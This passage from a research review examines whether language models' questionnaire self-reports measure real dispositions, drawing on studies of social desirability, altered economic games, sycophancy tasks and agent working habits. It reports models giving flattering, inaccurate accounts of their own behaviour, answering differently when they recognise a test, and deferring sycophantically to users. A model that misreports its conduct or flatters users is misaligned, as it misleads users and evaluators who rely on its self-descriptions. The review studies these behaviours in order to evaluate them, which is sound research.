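The experiment shows that the score depends on how recognisable the test is, but not whether the answers to single items or to larger batches better describe the model. GPT-4's scores on single items were all between 2.87 and 3.64, and a model that picks the middle option when it has little context would produce similar scores. If GPT-4 was doing this, the larger batches could be bringing out a self-description that a single item is too short to elicit.

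### Later tests of social desirability

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used the same design with questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public", either one item at a time or with the whole questionnaire in view. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw all the items. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but the same model reported more drinking on the alcohol questionnaire when it saw all the items.

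O'Malley points out that the design can't isolate recognition of the test, because showing all the items together also makes the prompt longer and mixes positive and negative statements. The population averages in the paper suggest that the models may instead have portrayed an ordinary person more accurately once they could see the whole questionnaire, which would produce the same changes without any tendency to give flattering answers. People in the general population score about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so a score of 17.5 portrays a random member of the public very poorly, and all 14 significant changes brought the models closer to the published averages. These averages are only a rough guide to the right answer, because they come from particular groups of people in Germany, Canada and elsewhere.

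In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) directly controlled the motive to look good. They had nine recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer the questionnaire as 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. The models answered twice as each character, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. They then compared the two sets of scores for each model and trait, which gave 45 comparisons.

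With ordinary rating scales, all 45 scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction. The researchers then presented the same 60 statements in pairs and asked which in each pair was more accurate. The two statements concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable, so a character could no longer endorse every desirable statement. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the characters' assigned profiles somewhat less well than the ratings did, but the comparison favoured the ratings, since 60 ratings yield twice as many answers as 30 pairs.

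These results show that models can identify which answers look good and give them on request. Like the target scores, the results don't show how much models do this unasked. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes some evidence that they do. When researchers ask models directly about their values, the models avoid endorsing less desirable ones such as hedonism, but they express those values when answering indirect questions about particular situations.

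However, newer models' profiles are not flattering on every trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took a Big Five inventory 20 times. It scored well above the human average on conscientiousness (4.69 against 3.55), openness and agreeableness, and well below it on neuroticism. But its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. A model that gave the most desirable answer to everything would have scored high on extraversion too. GPT-5 may give the desirable answer only for some traits, or developers may have trained it to describe itself as helpful and calm but not as outgoing.

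Recognising the test can't fully explain flattering answers. The nine commercial models that Shao and colleagues tested had a flattering profile even though each item appeared in a separate conversation. A flattering answer may also be true, and only a model's behaviour outside the questionnaire can show whether it is.

### A familiar game with new payoffs

With economic games, researchers can test more directly whether a model is repeating what it has read. They can change the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer advantageous, then see whether the model responds to the new payoffs or still behaves as the literature describes. Bin Tareaf did this with the twelve small open models in the SILICA benchmark.

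In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. To maximise points, a responder should reject any offer below 40. People in the standard game tend to reject offers below about 30, so a responder who only repeated memorised human behaviour would accept 33 or 37 points when rejecting would have earned 40.

Only offers between about 30 and 40 points can distinguish the two kinds of responder, because both reject lower offers and accept higher ones. At first, each model played against a copy of itself, and seven of the nine models Bin Tareaf examined never received an offer in that range. He therefore gave every model the same list of offers, from 10 to 50 points and including 33 and 37, under both sets of payoffs. He then looked for a threshold for each model, which seems from his descriptions to be the highest offer the model usually rejected.

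| Pattern | Model | Standard threshold | Threshold when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the payoffs require | R1-Distill | Not reported in the main text | 37 |
| Moves up | Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Moves up | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Appears only with the new payoffs | Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Moves down | Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Moves down | Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Doesn't move | Three models | Same in both | Same in both |
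| No threshold with the new payoffs | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1-8B | Varies | None |

R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Its reasoning training may explain why it differed from the other models, but the study can't establish this because no other model in it had such training. The study also didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, since Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models.

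He counts Qwen2.5-7B as having moved only part of the way. But if its threshold of 40 means the same as the other thresholds, it usually rejected 37 as well. At exactly 40 both choices pay the same, so the model may have followed the payoffs too, but less reliably than R1-Distill.

### Could a social preference explain the thresholds?

Bin Tareaf interprets a threshold of 30 in the altered game as a memorised boundary. This interpretation assumes that a responder who understood the payoffs would care only about its own points. We can use the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which has terms for envy ($\alpha$) and guilt ($\beta$), to check what a responder who dislikes inequality would do.

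The answer depends on what the proposer gets after a rejection, and the article specifies only the responder's 40 points. Suppose the proposer gets nothing, as in the standard game. Rejecting then puts the responder 40 points ahead, which is worth $40 - 40\beta$. Accepting an offer of $s$ is worth $s - \alpha(100 - 2s)$, as before. The responder should reject any offer below

$$s^* = \frac{100\,\alpha + 40(1-\beta)}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

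In the standard game, the threshold was $100\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. The new payoffs should therefore raise it by $40(1-\beta)/(1+2\alpha)$, which is 40 points for a selfish responder and less for one who feels envy or guilt. Other assumptions about the proposer's payoff give different thresholds.

| Proposer's payoff after a rejection | Selfish ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | Mild guilt ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.2$) | Envy and guilt ($\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.6$) |
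|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | 34.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 45.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the proposer gets nothing, a partial move of the threshold can be a sign of a social preference. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.6, a responder rejects offers below about 27 in the standard game and below about 35 in the altered one, as Qwen3-14B did. Its offers of 50 points also fit, because a proposer with a $\beta$ above 0.5 should offer half.

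Even Qwen3-32B, which Bin Tareaf calls the clearest case of a memorised boundary, could have been following a preference. A responder with mild guilt and no envy would accept every offer in the standard game and reject offers below 32 in the altered one. It would accept 33 points rather than reject and get 40, because rejecting would leave the other player with nothing. Mild guilt doesn't explain why the model offered 49 points as a proposer, but the model may have expected lower offers to be rejected. If the proposer gets 40 or 60 points after a rejection, inequality aversion can't produce a threshold of 30, so memory would better explain that threshold.

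A downward move is much harder to explain by a dislike of inequality. The threshold can fall only if $\beta$ is above 1, meaning that the responder would throw points away just to be less far ahead. For Qwen2.5-14B to drop from 33 to 10, $\beta$ would have to be about 2 or more. A proposer with a $\beta$ that high would offer half, but Qwen2.5-14B offered only 40 points. Mistral's standard threshold of 50 is itself inconsistent with a dislike of inequality, because it implies that the model usually rejected an equal split.

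An unchanged threshold is also hard to explain. Very strong envy could keep it just below 50 in both versions, and a small rise could go unnoticed because the listed offers are 3 to 10 points apart. But Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected essentially every offer in the standard game, where rejecting earns nothing. This looks more like a tendency to answer "reject" than a preference about payoffs.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even when that meant taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation. A habit of answering "accept" would produce this result, but so would a preference for the largest combined total. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, accepting gives the two players 100 points in total, compared with 40 for rejecting.

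The test would be much easier to interpret if a rejection gave the responder 40 points and the proposer 60, the same result as an offer of 40. Anyone who wanted more points, more equality or both should then reject offers below 40 and accept those above, so envy or guilt could no longer explain a threshold of 30.

### Signs of a learned script

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides clearer evidence that some models follow a familiar pattern. When people play a fixed number of rounds, they often defect in the last one, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better for a player, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. A preference about payoffs can't easily explain this, because the payoffs were the same in all ten rounds. Three of the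 ten models with usable results defected in the final round despite having no incentive to.

Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised each experiment from its instructions, and their answers didn't predict how they played. With only twelve models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, but the result is a reason not to treat recognition as proof that a model's choices come from memory.

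Another of his games shows how easily a researcher can mistake something else for memory. Players were paired from 24 copies of a model, and each player had to pick a name from a list of ten. Over time, the whole group could settle on one name. In five models, the players agreed in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. They seemed to reproduce the outcome of a famous experiment without the negotiation that led to it.

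But every player had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each player, the five models took 75–129 interactions to settle on a name. Before, they had taken 50, the earliest point at which the analysis could detect agreement, so the fixed order had hidden the negotiation. The groups still settled on the same name as before, so the players shared a preference for it. That preference must come from their training, but not necessarily from having read about the experiment.

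## Whether self-reports predict behaviour in controlled tasks

If a model describes itself as cautious on a questionnaire, a researcher can give it a task in which caution matters and see whether it acts cautiously. This tests the predictive validity of the questionnaire score. A score that predicts behaviour is useful even if the model recognised the questionnaire or gave flattering answers.

### What counts as a good prediction

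Personality scores predict single acts poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the usual correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour at 0.20 or less, citing work going back to the psychologist Walter Mischel in 1968. At a correlation of 0.20, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour. Broad traits summarise what someone does in many situations, and any single act also has other causes. For example, an agreeable person may refuse a favour because they have a train to catch.

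Psychologists predict behaviour better when they ask about the specific act rather than general traits. According to Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behaviour, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel (the subjective norm), and how much control they think they have over the act. A questionnaire based on this theory would ask whether you intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether you are a cautious person. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found that intentions correlated with behaviour at about 0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variation in behaviour.

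It would therefore be unfair to expect a model's Big Five scores to predict single acts much better than 0.20. But both human figures come from comparing different people, while several of the studies below compare repeated runs of one model.

### The personality illusion

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (This is not the Han who led the contamination study.) The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

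| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Risk-taking |
| Implicit association test | Matches names or terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of stereotyped associations |
| Factual questions | Answers, rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether it stays the same |
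| Moral dilemmas | Answers, then answers again after seeing that a user disagrees | Sycophancy, meaning how often it switches to the user's view |

Research on people suggested a direction for each association between a trait and a task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some larger models did better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen3-235B result was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models could easily be luck.

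However, this analysis could have missed a real disposition. Each model answered under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition, and the researchers looked for links within each model. Suppose a model has a fixed level of caution $\theta$. Its questionnaire score $x_s$ and its behaviour $y_s$ in setting $s$ are then

$$x_s = \theta + e_s \qquad\qquad y_s = c\,\theta + u_s$$

where $c$ is how strongly caution affects behaviour, and $e_s$ and $u_s$ are deviations in that setting. Since $\theta$ is the same in every setting, it can't contribute to the correlation, which depends only on whether the deviations match. The questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, so there is little reason why they should. A model whose caution completely determined its average play could still have a correlation of zero.

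Han and colleagues also analysed groups of models together, which allows lasting differences between models to affect the results, but the pattern was no more consistent. That counts against the questionnaires, although 12 models is a small sample for this purpose, and eight of them came from two families.

Their experiment with persona prompts avoids the problem by creating large differences on purpose. The researchers told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether they could detect the persona from the results. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had the agreeable persona were about 50 times higher. When sycophancy was one standard deviation higher, those odds were only about 3% higher, and at most 38% higher with any style of prompt. The self-regulation persona likewise changed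 the self-reports but did not significantly change how many cards the models turned over.

In the paper's ICML 2026 version, the researchers conclude that models "sound like they have a coherent personality" but that their words are a poor guide to their behaviour. Yet prompts that assigned models an orientation did change their choices in the centipede game and Port of Mars. Those prompts specified how much weight to give other people's payoffs, which is what players had to decide in these games. An instruction to be agreeable gives much less guidance on whether to change your mind about a moral dilemma, since a kind person may well stand firm. A persona prompt may change behaviour mainly when it clearly implies a particular choice.

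### Asking about the act itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, then tested whether the Big Five was the wrong instrument. They gave versions of the same four tasks to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini. The models answered either the Big Five Inventory or questions about their planned behaviour, and did the tasks either in the same conversation or in a separate one.

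Each task had two policies and a version of the planned-behaviour questions for each. For the moral dilemmas, one policy was to rely on independent judgement and the other was to defer to others when uncertain. The model rated its attitude, perceived pressure, control and intention on a seven-point scale, and the researchers then scored how well its behaviour fitted the policy. The prompts did not tell the model to be consistent. With 27 settings and two policies, each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. The researchers calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour for each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

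| Task | Best planned-behaviour measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Card game | Intention | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

The first three tasks are volitional, meaning they measure deliberate choices. Within a single conversation, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour on these tasks was +0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. The Big Five did not reliably predict behaviour. Only three of its 88 correlations were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

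### Two clusters instead of a trend

The +0.40 isn't comparable to the human 0.47, because most of it comes from the contrast between the two policies. Take a model that rates independent judgement at 6.5 and deferring at 4. When asked about independence, it never gives in to the user, which fits that policy perfectly, but when asked about deferring, it gives in only 43% of the time, which is a worse fit. The 54 pairs will then form two clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation across both will be high even if the ratings predict nothing within either cluster.

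The published graphs show such clusters for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The card game is the only task in which ratings and behaviour also vary together within a policy. For the other tasks, the correlation mainly measures whether a model more strongly endorses the policy it follows more closely, so each model and task provides roughly one comparison instead of 54.

The reported 95% interval for sycophancy, +0.39 to +0.53, is too narrow because it treats all the pairs as separate evidence. In a related analysis that allowed for similarity between pairs from the same model, the estimate was +0.53, with an interval of +0.09 to +0.98. The correlation was positive in ten of 11 models for honesty and in eight of ten for sycophancy, so self-reports and behaviour are probably linked within a conversation, but we know little about the size of the link.

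The negative correlation for implicit bias may also come from the scoring. If a model makes equally stereotyped associations in every setting, its behaviour fits the policy of unbiased categorisation badly and the policy of quick, intuitive categorisation well. If it also endorses the unbiased policy more, as a commercial assistant probably would, the correlation will be strongly negative even though its behaviour never changed. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it worse. But when they used the raw bias scores and compared each setting under the two policies, they found only a weak link in that direction (0.16). The simpler explanation is that the models endorse unbiased categorisation but still make stereotyped associations.

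### How answering can change the behaviour

Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If it has just strongly agreed that it intends to rely on its own judgement, giving in to a user a moment later would be inconsistent with that answer. The self-report can therefore predict the model's behaviour because it helped to cause that behaviour.

The average results for the 11 models suggest that this effect is large:

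| Questions earlier in the conversation | Switched to the user's view | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgement, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

Even answering the Big Five Inventory, which doesn't mention the tasks, reduced the models' sycophancy by more than two-thirds and made them take more risks. Questions about deferring also made the models defer less than they did with no questions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any self-description brings traits and values into the conversation, where they affect what the model writes next. A safety test that asked a model about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation could therefore make the model look far less sycophantic than it is with ordinary users.

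Putting the self-report and the task in separate conversations removes this influence, and the correlation for sycophancy then disappeared. Self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but behaviour was uncorrelated (−0.02), and it almost reversed in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour. Qwen3-235B had been among the most consistent models within a single conversation, but its correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

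The surviving correlation for honesty is the best evidence that models can report something accurate about their own behaviour. But it depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlations were 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the others had 0.15 or less. The averaging method gives extra weight to very high correlations, and a method closer to a plain average gave 0.34 instead of 0.53. A model could also endorse the right policy by luck, since it had only two to choose between.

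Kocielnik and colleagues tried to strengthen the link by assigning 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. This made self-reports more repeatable, with the correlation between openness scores from the two arrangements rising from 0.01 to 0.61. But the correlation between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations fell to 0.38 for honesty and rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy. These personas are a weak test of whether character affects behaviour, because being a discus thrower doesn't imply much about how someone would behave in either task.

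That 0.01 also changes how we should read the Big Five's failure to predict behaviour. Without personas, the correlations for all five traits were between 0.01 and 0.10, so a model's scores varied around its average almost entirely by chance, with no lasting differences between settings. The experiment shows that these chance fluctuations don't predict a model's behaviour, but its average score might still do so.

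Testing whether self-reports predict behaviour requires comparing models with one another. Kocielnik and colleagues compared 11 models on eight pairs of traits and tasks and found two significant links. Models with higher neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as would be expected in people, but models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what would be expected. Two conflicting results from so few models are weak evidence either way.

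### Do the scores rank models correctly?

Jung and colleagues compared 17 models using established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, which are more specific than the Big Five traits. They compared the scores with what the models did when users asked for help. One model couldn't follow the instructions for these practical tasks, which left 16.

To measure sexism, the researchers had each model write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men and counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to ten large American cities, and the researchers compared how well off those neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld values such as loyalty or respect for authority.

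The questionnaires agreed with one another roughly as they do in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and they were negative for sexism and racism. Models with lower racism scores tended to give Black users worse recommendations relative to white users.

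Model size may explain part of the result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in neighbourhood advantage index between recommendations for white and Black users rose steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, had a gap very close to zero. A model can steer users by race only if it has learned which neighbourhoods are rich or poor, and a very small model may choose almost at random. If larger models are also better at giving acceptable questionnaire answers, size alone could produce a negative correlation.

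This explanation doesn't make the questionnaire a reliable guide to behaviour. A company that chose the model with the lowest racism score would still risk choosing one that discriminates more. But the explanation does mean that the correlation isn't evidence that low-scoring models have hidden racist attitudes.

The measure of sexism has a more serious problem, because the published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "I admire her and her work" therefore contains two listed words, while "I admire him and his work" contains one. If the analysis followed that list, two letters that were identical except for the pronouns would count as sexist. All 16 models scored above 1.4, where 1 means no difference, and pronouns could account for some of that. Behavioural measures need evidence of validity as much as questionnaires do, because a good questionnaire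 can fail to predict scores on a bad behavioural measure.

The sample is also small. With 16 models, a correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations between questionnaires, which Jung and colleagues count as a success, also fall just short of this.

Jung and colleagues suggest that items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible and would explain why the failures were worst on the most sensitive subjects. A model that has learned to reject sexist statements hasn't necessarily learned to describe men and women in the same way.

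### Questionnaires against replies to users

A questionnaire that fails to rank models correctly could still identify a single model's most prominent traits. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Woojung Song and colleagues tested this on eight open models, using 104 questions that people had put to chatbots or advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in personality questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable, for example, if people who scored higher on agreeableness rated it as more similar to their own thinking.

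The researchers calculated the probability that each model would produce each reply. A model's agreeableness score, for example, was the average log probability of the agreeable replies. The researchers then ranked the traits within each model and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires.

| Comparison | Ten basic values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
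| Replies with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. People's questionnaire scores, however, helped predict which replies they would identify with, so the two methods measure at least partly related things.

Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaires produce coherent profiles because their wording makes it obvious what they measure. They rewrote the items to disguise the traits, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five Inventory, the trait an item measures explained 49% of the variation in a model's item scores with the original wording and 24% with the new wording, where chance would give about 9%. The drop was smaller and less certain for the values questionnaire,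 from 53% to 43%. Recognisable wording therefore seems to contribute to the coherence, though rewriting may also have made some items worse measures of their traits.

Personas again affected questionnaire answers more than behaviour. When the prompt gave the models an age, gender, education level or political orientation, their answers about values shifted in much the same way as the answers of real groups differ. The similarity, where 1 would mean shifts in exactly the same direction, averaged 0.60 on the longer questionnaire but −0.03 for the replies.

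But the probability of a reply depends on more than the values it expresses. Each additional word lowers it, though the gap between the methods remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length. Their formula also doesn't compare a reply with the other four replies to the same question. If the agreeable replies happen to belong to questions with more predictable answers, every model will look more agreeable than it should. This adds noise to the rankings and could exaggerate the disagreement. The replies were also fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show which values the models express in their own words.

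### Was it the wrong instrument?

Defenders of self-reports can fairly say that the Big Five was never meant to predict how many cards someone turns over. The best Big Five correlations on the volitional tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, with 95% intervals reaching about 0.2. Models therefore did worse than the human benchmark, but by less than a comparison with the 0.40 for planned behaviour suggests.

A fairer test would average a model's behaviour over many different situations. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and that the acts correlate at 0.10 with one another. The trait's correlation with the average of all 20 is then

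$$\frac{20 \times 0.20}{\sqrt{20 + 20 \times 19 \times 0.10}} \approx 0.53$$

A broad trait can therefore predict someone's general behaviour well even if it predicts each act poorly. Han, Kocielnik and their colleagues analysed each task separately, so they could not have found this pattern.

More specific questions seem to help, but they have to be close to the behaviour. Fish and colleagues support this with their finding that models' answers about risky activities were linked to the riskiness of their advice, because they compared different models. Jung and colleagues' questionnaires were also narrower than the Big Five, but they asked for opinions about women and Black people, not about how the model intended to write a letter or recommend a neighbourhood. A questionnaire about planned behaviour in those tasks might have done better. Even very specific questions can fail once the answers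 are no longer in view, as happened with sycophancy.

Personality inventories were attractive largely because a short one might predict behaviour that nobody had thought to test. A planned-behaviour questionnaire also loses this advantage, because the researcher has to name the behaviour in advance, and by then it may be easier to run the task. Kocielnik and colleagues' main experiment took about 103,000 model calls and cost roughly $200. Self-reports would be much more useful where the behaviour is expensive or dangerous to test, but researchers can't assume that a link found in a card game will hold for such behaviour.

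## Whether scores predict what agents do in everyday tasks

Everyday agent tasks differ from questionnaires and short laboratory tasks in several ways. An AI agent that plans a holiday might search the web, ask the user about dates, write an itinerary and then revise it. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a small early difference, such as whether the agent asks a question, can change everything that follows. Users, sellers and other agents also react to what it does. The agent has a job to finish, which may conflict with the trait being measured. For example, if the user's requirements contradict each other, an honest agent would say so, but quietly dropping one of them produces a neater plan. The user's request also gives no sign that honesty is being measured.

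Averaging over the many decisions in a long task should make prediction easier, but only if agents have consistent tendencies in the first place.

### Working habits that identify a model

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tendencies in how agents handle everyday requests that allow more than one reasonable approach. The researchers recorded how the agents worked rather than how well they performed. When a user asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, for example, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

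Three of the researchers and three language models separately read 408 runs by eight models and proposed habits to record, based on how the agents differed. The researchers merged the 716 proposals into 23 habits, such as when an agent asks questions, how it handles missing information and how it revises its work after criticism.

They then had 18 models do 86 new tasks three times each, for 4,644 runs in total. The agents could search the web, run code and ask questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model, which was not told which agent had produced each run, labelled each habit in it. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the model's label matched theirs 84% of the time.

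A model's profile is how often it shows each behaviour. To test whether profiles are stable, Song and colleagues built one from a random subset of the tasks, then looked for the most similar profile among those built from the remaining tasks.

| Tasks in the first profile | Matched to the same model | Matched to the same family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 64% |
| 9 (about 10%) | 80% | 99% |
| 43 (half) | 90% | 100% |

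Guessing would find the right model less than 10% of the time. With half the tasks, every mistake confused two models of the same family, which often work in much the same way. The three GPT-5.6 models, for example, had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical profiles.

This is good evidence of lasting tendencies, because the two profiles have no tasks in common and the tasks range from recipes to cybersecurity. However, all the agents had the same instructions, tools and simulated user, so a model might work differently in another product. Some of the habits, such as using emoji, have little to do with character.

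The habits don't obviously combine into a few broad traits, such as conscientiousness, which we might expect to make an agent check its results, cite its sources and keep to earlier requirements. On average, knowing one habit reduced the uncertainty about another by only 3.4%, and only 15 of the 253 pairs of habits had a large association. This analysis compared individual runs, which vary a lot by chance, so it could have missed links between models' average habits.

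### What models say about their habits

Running and labelling thousands of tasks is expensive, so Song and colleagues tested whether the models could accurately report their own habits. They turned each habit into a multiple-choice question and gave the 23 questions to 14 of the models. They prompted the models to report what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do. Each model answered every question ten times in separate calls, with the options in varying orders.

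On average, the behaviour a model reported most often matched its most common actual behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with the 33.3% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest match rate, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 34.8%.

| Situation | Commonest answer | Share of answers | Share of relevant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user criticises the work | Admits its own mistake and corrects it | 96% | 23% |
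| The agent could ask the user questions | Asks both before and after its first full answer | 91% | 16% |
| The requirements conflict | Explains the conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Earlier requirements still apply to a later version | Applies them inconsistently | 68% | 27% |
| The user has given personal details | Uses them to shape the answer | 100% | 96% |

The two percentages in each row can differ even for a model with perfect self-knowledge. If its most common behaviour occurs in 60% of runs, it should choose that option every time when asked what it usually does. But some answers were plainly wrong. All 14 models reported that they usually admit their mistakes, though one gave another answer equally often. Admitting mistakes was the most common observed behaviour for only one model.

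Many of the wrong answers are flattering and read like a description of a good assistant. But the models' answers also understated how consistently they apply earlier requirements, so a bias toward flattering answers can't explain all the errors.

### A fairer baseline

A model shows self-knowledge only if its description of itself predicts its behavior better than its description of assistants in general does. Beating random guessing is not enough, because someone who had never seen the model could still guess that it uses the personal details it is given, as nearly all assistants do.

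Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with the behaviour of the other 13 models. Agreement was 48.7%, only 2.2 percentage points lower than with the model's own behaviour. So the answers beat random guessing almost entirely because they reflect what assistants typically do. The difference ranged from −11 to +25 points across the models, so an average of 2.2 could easily be due to chance.

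Another baseline is to predict that every model does whatever is most common across all models. This would probably predict behaviour better than the self-reports do, because the observed profiles of two different models have an average similarity of 0.80, so the most common behaviour of one will often be the most common behaviour of another. If the baseline does better, a user who wanted to know how a model behaves would learn more from observing other models than from its self-reports.

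On the same scale, the models' self-reports had a similarity of 0.48 to their own behaviour, compared with 0.58 for random answers. This comparison makes the self-reports look worse than they are. An agent that does one thing in 60% of runs and another in 40%, and correctly reports the more common one all ten times, gets a similarity of only 0.60. Random answers are spread over several options, which raises their similarity.

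Claude Opus 5 may be an exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the habits and other models' behaviour on only 31.8%, so they seem to reflect something specific to it. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also described themselves better than they described other models, by 18 and 10 points. Perhaps more capable models describe themselves more accurately, but Qwen 3.7 Max described other models better than itself, by 9 points. More models would have to be tested to find out.

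Models' questionnaire answers can be distinctive too. Shao and colleagues could usually tell which of nine models had filled in their questionnaires. A model can therefore have recognisable ways of working and of answering questions, even if its answers don't describe how it works. When self-reports fail to predict behaviour, that doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

Habits also seem harder to change than questionnaire scores. Persona prompts moved GPT-4o's extraversion score across almost the whole scale. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each habit, the average frequency of these behaviours rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of emoji and other decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but detailed commentary between tool calls rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model's rarest behaviour is a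 demanding target and some of these behaviours may be difficult for it.

### Telling models apart by habits and by values

Researchers could also describe an agent's conduct with concepts from human psychology. Song and colleagues compared the habits they used to describe agents with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as benevolence, security and achievement. Language models judged both from the same 408 runs of eight models on 17 tasks that the researchers hadn't used to develop the habits. A program then had to match two runs to the two models that produced them, on a task it had not seen before.

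It was right 92.2% of the time using the habits and 72.8% using the values, where chance is 50%. This shows that ratings of human values preserve less of what distinguishes one agent from another than the habits do. It doesn't show that questionnaires perform worse than observation, because the values came from what the agents did.

The comparison was biased towards the habits, because the researchers had chosen them by looking for differences between these same eight models and used 23 habits but only ten values. The judges also agreed much more on habits (0.72, where 1 is perfect) than on values (0.38), so some of the gap comes from noisy ratings. But another research group's list of 46 agent actions reached 87.2%. Concrete descriptions of what an agent does therefore seem to work better than values even without that advantage.

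### Values in task runs

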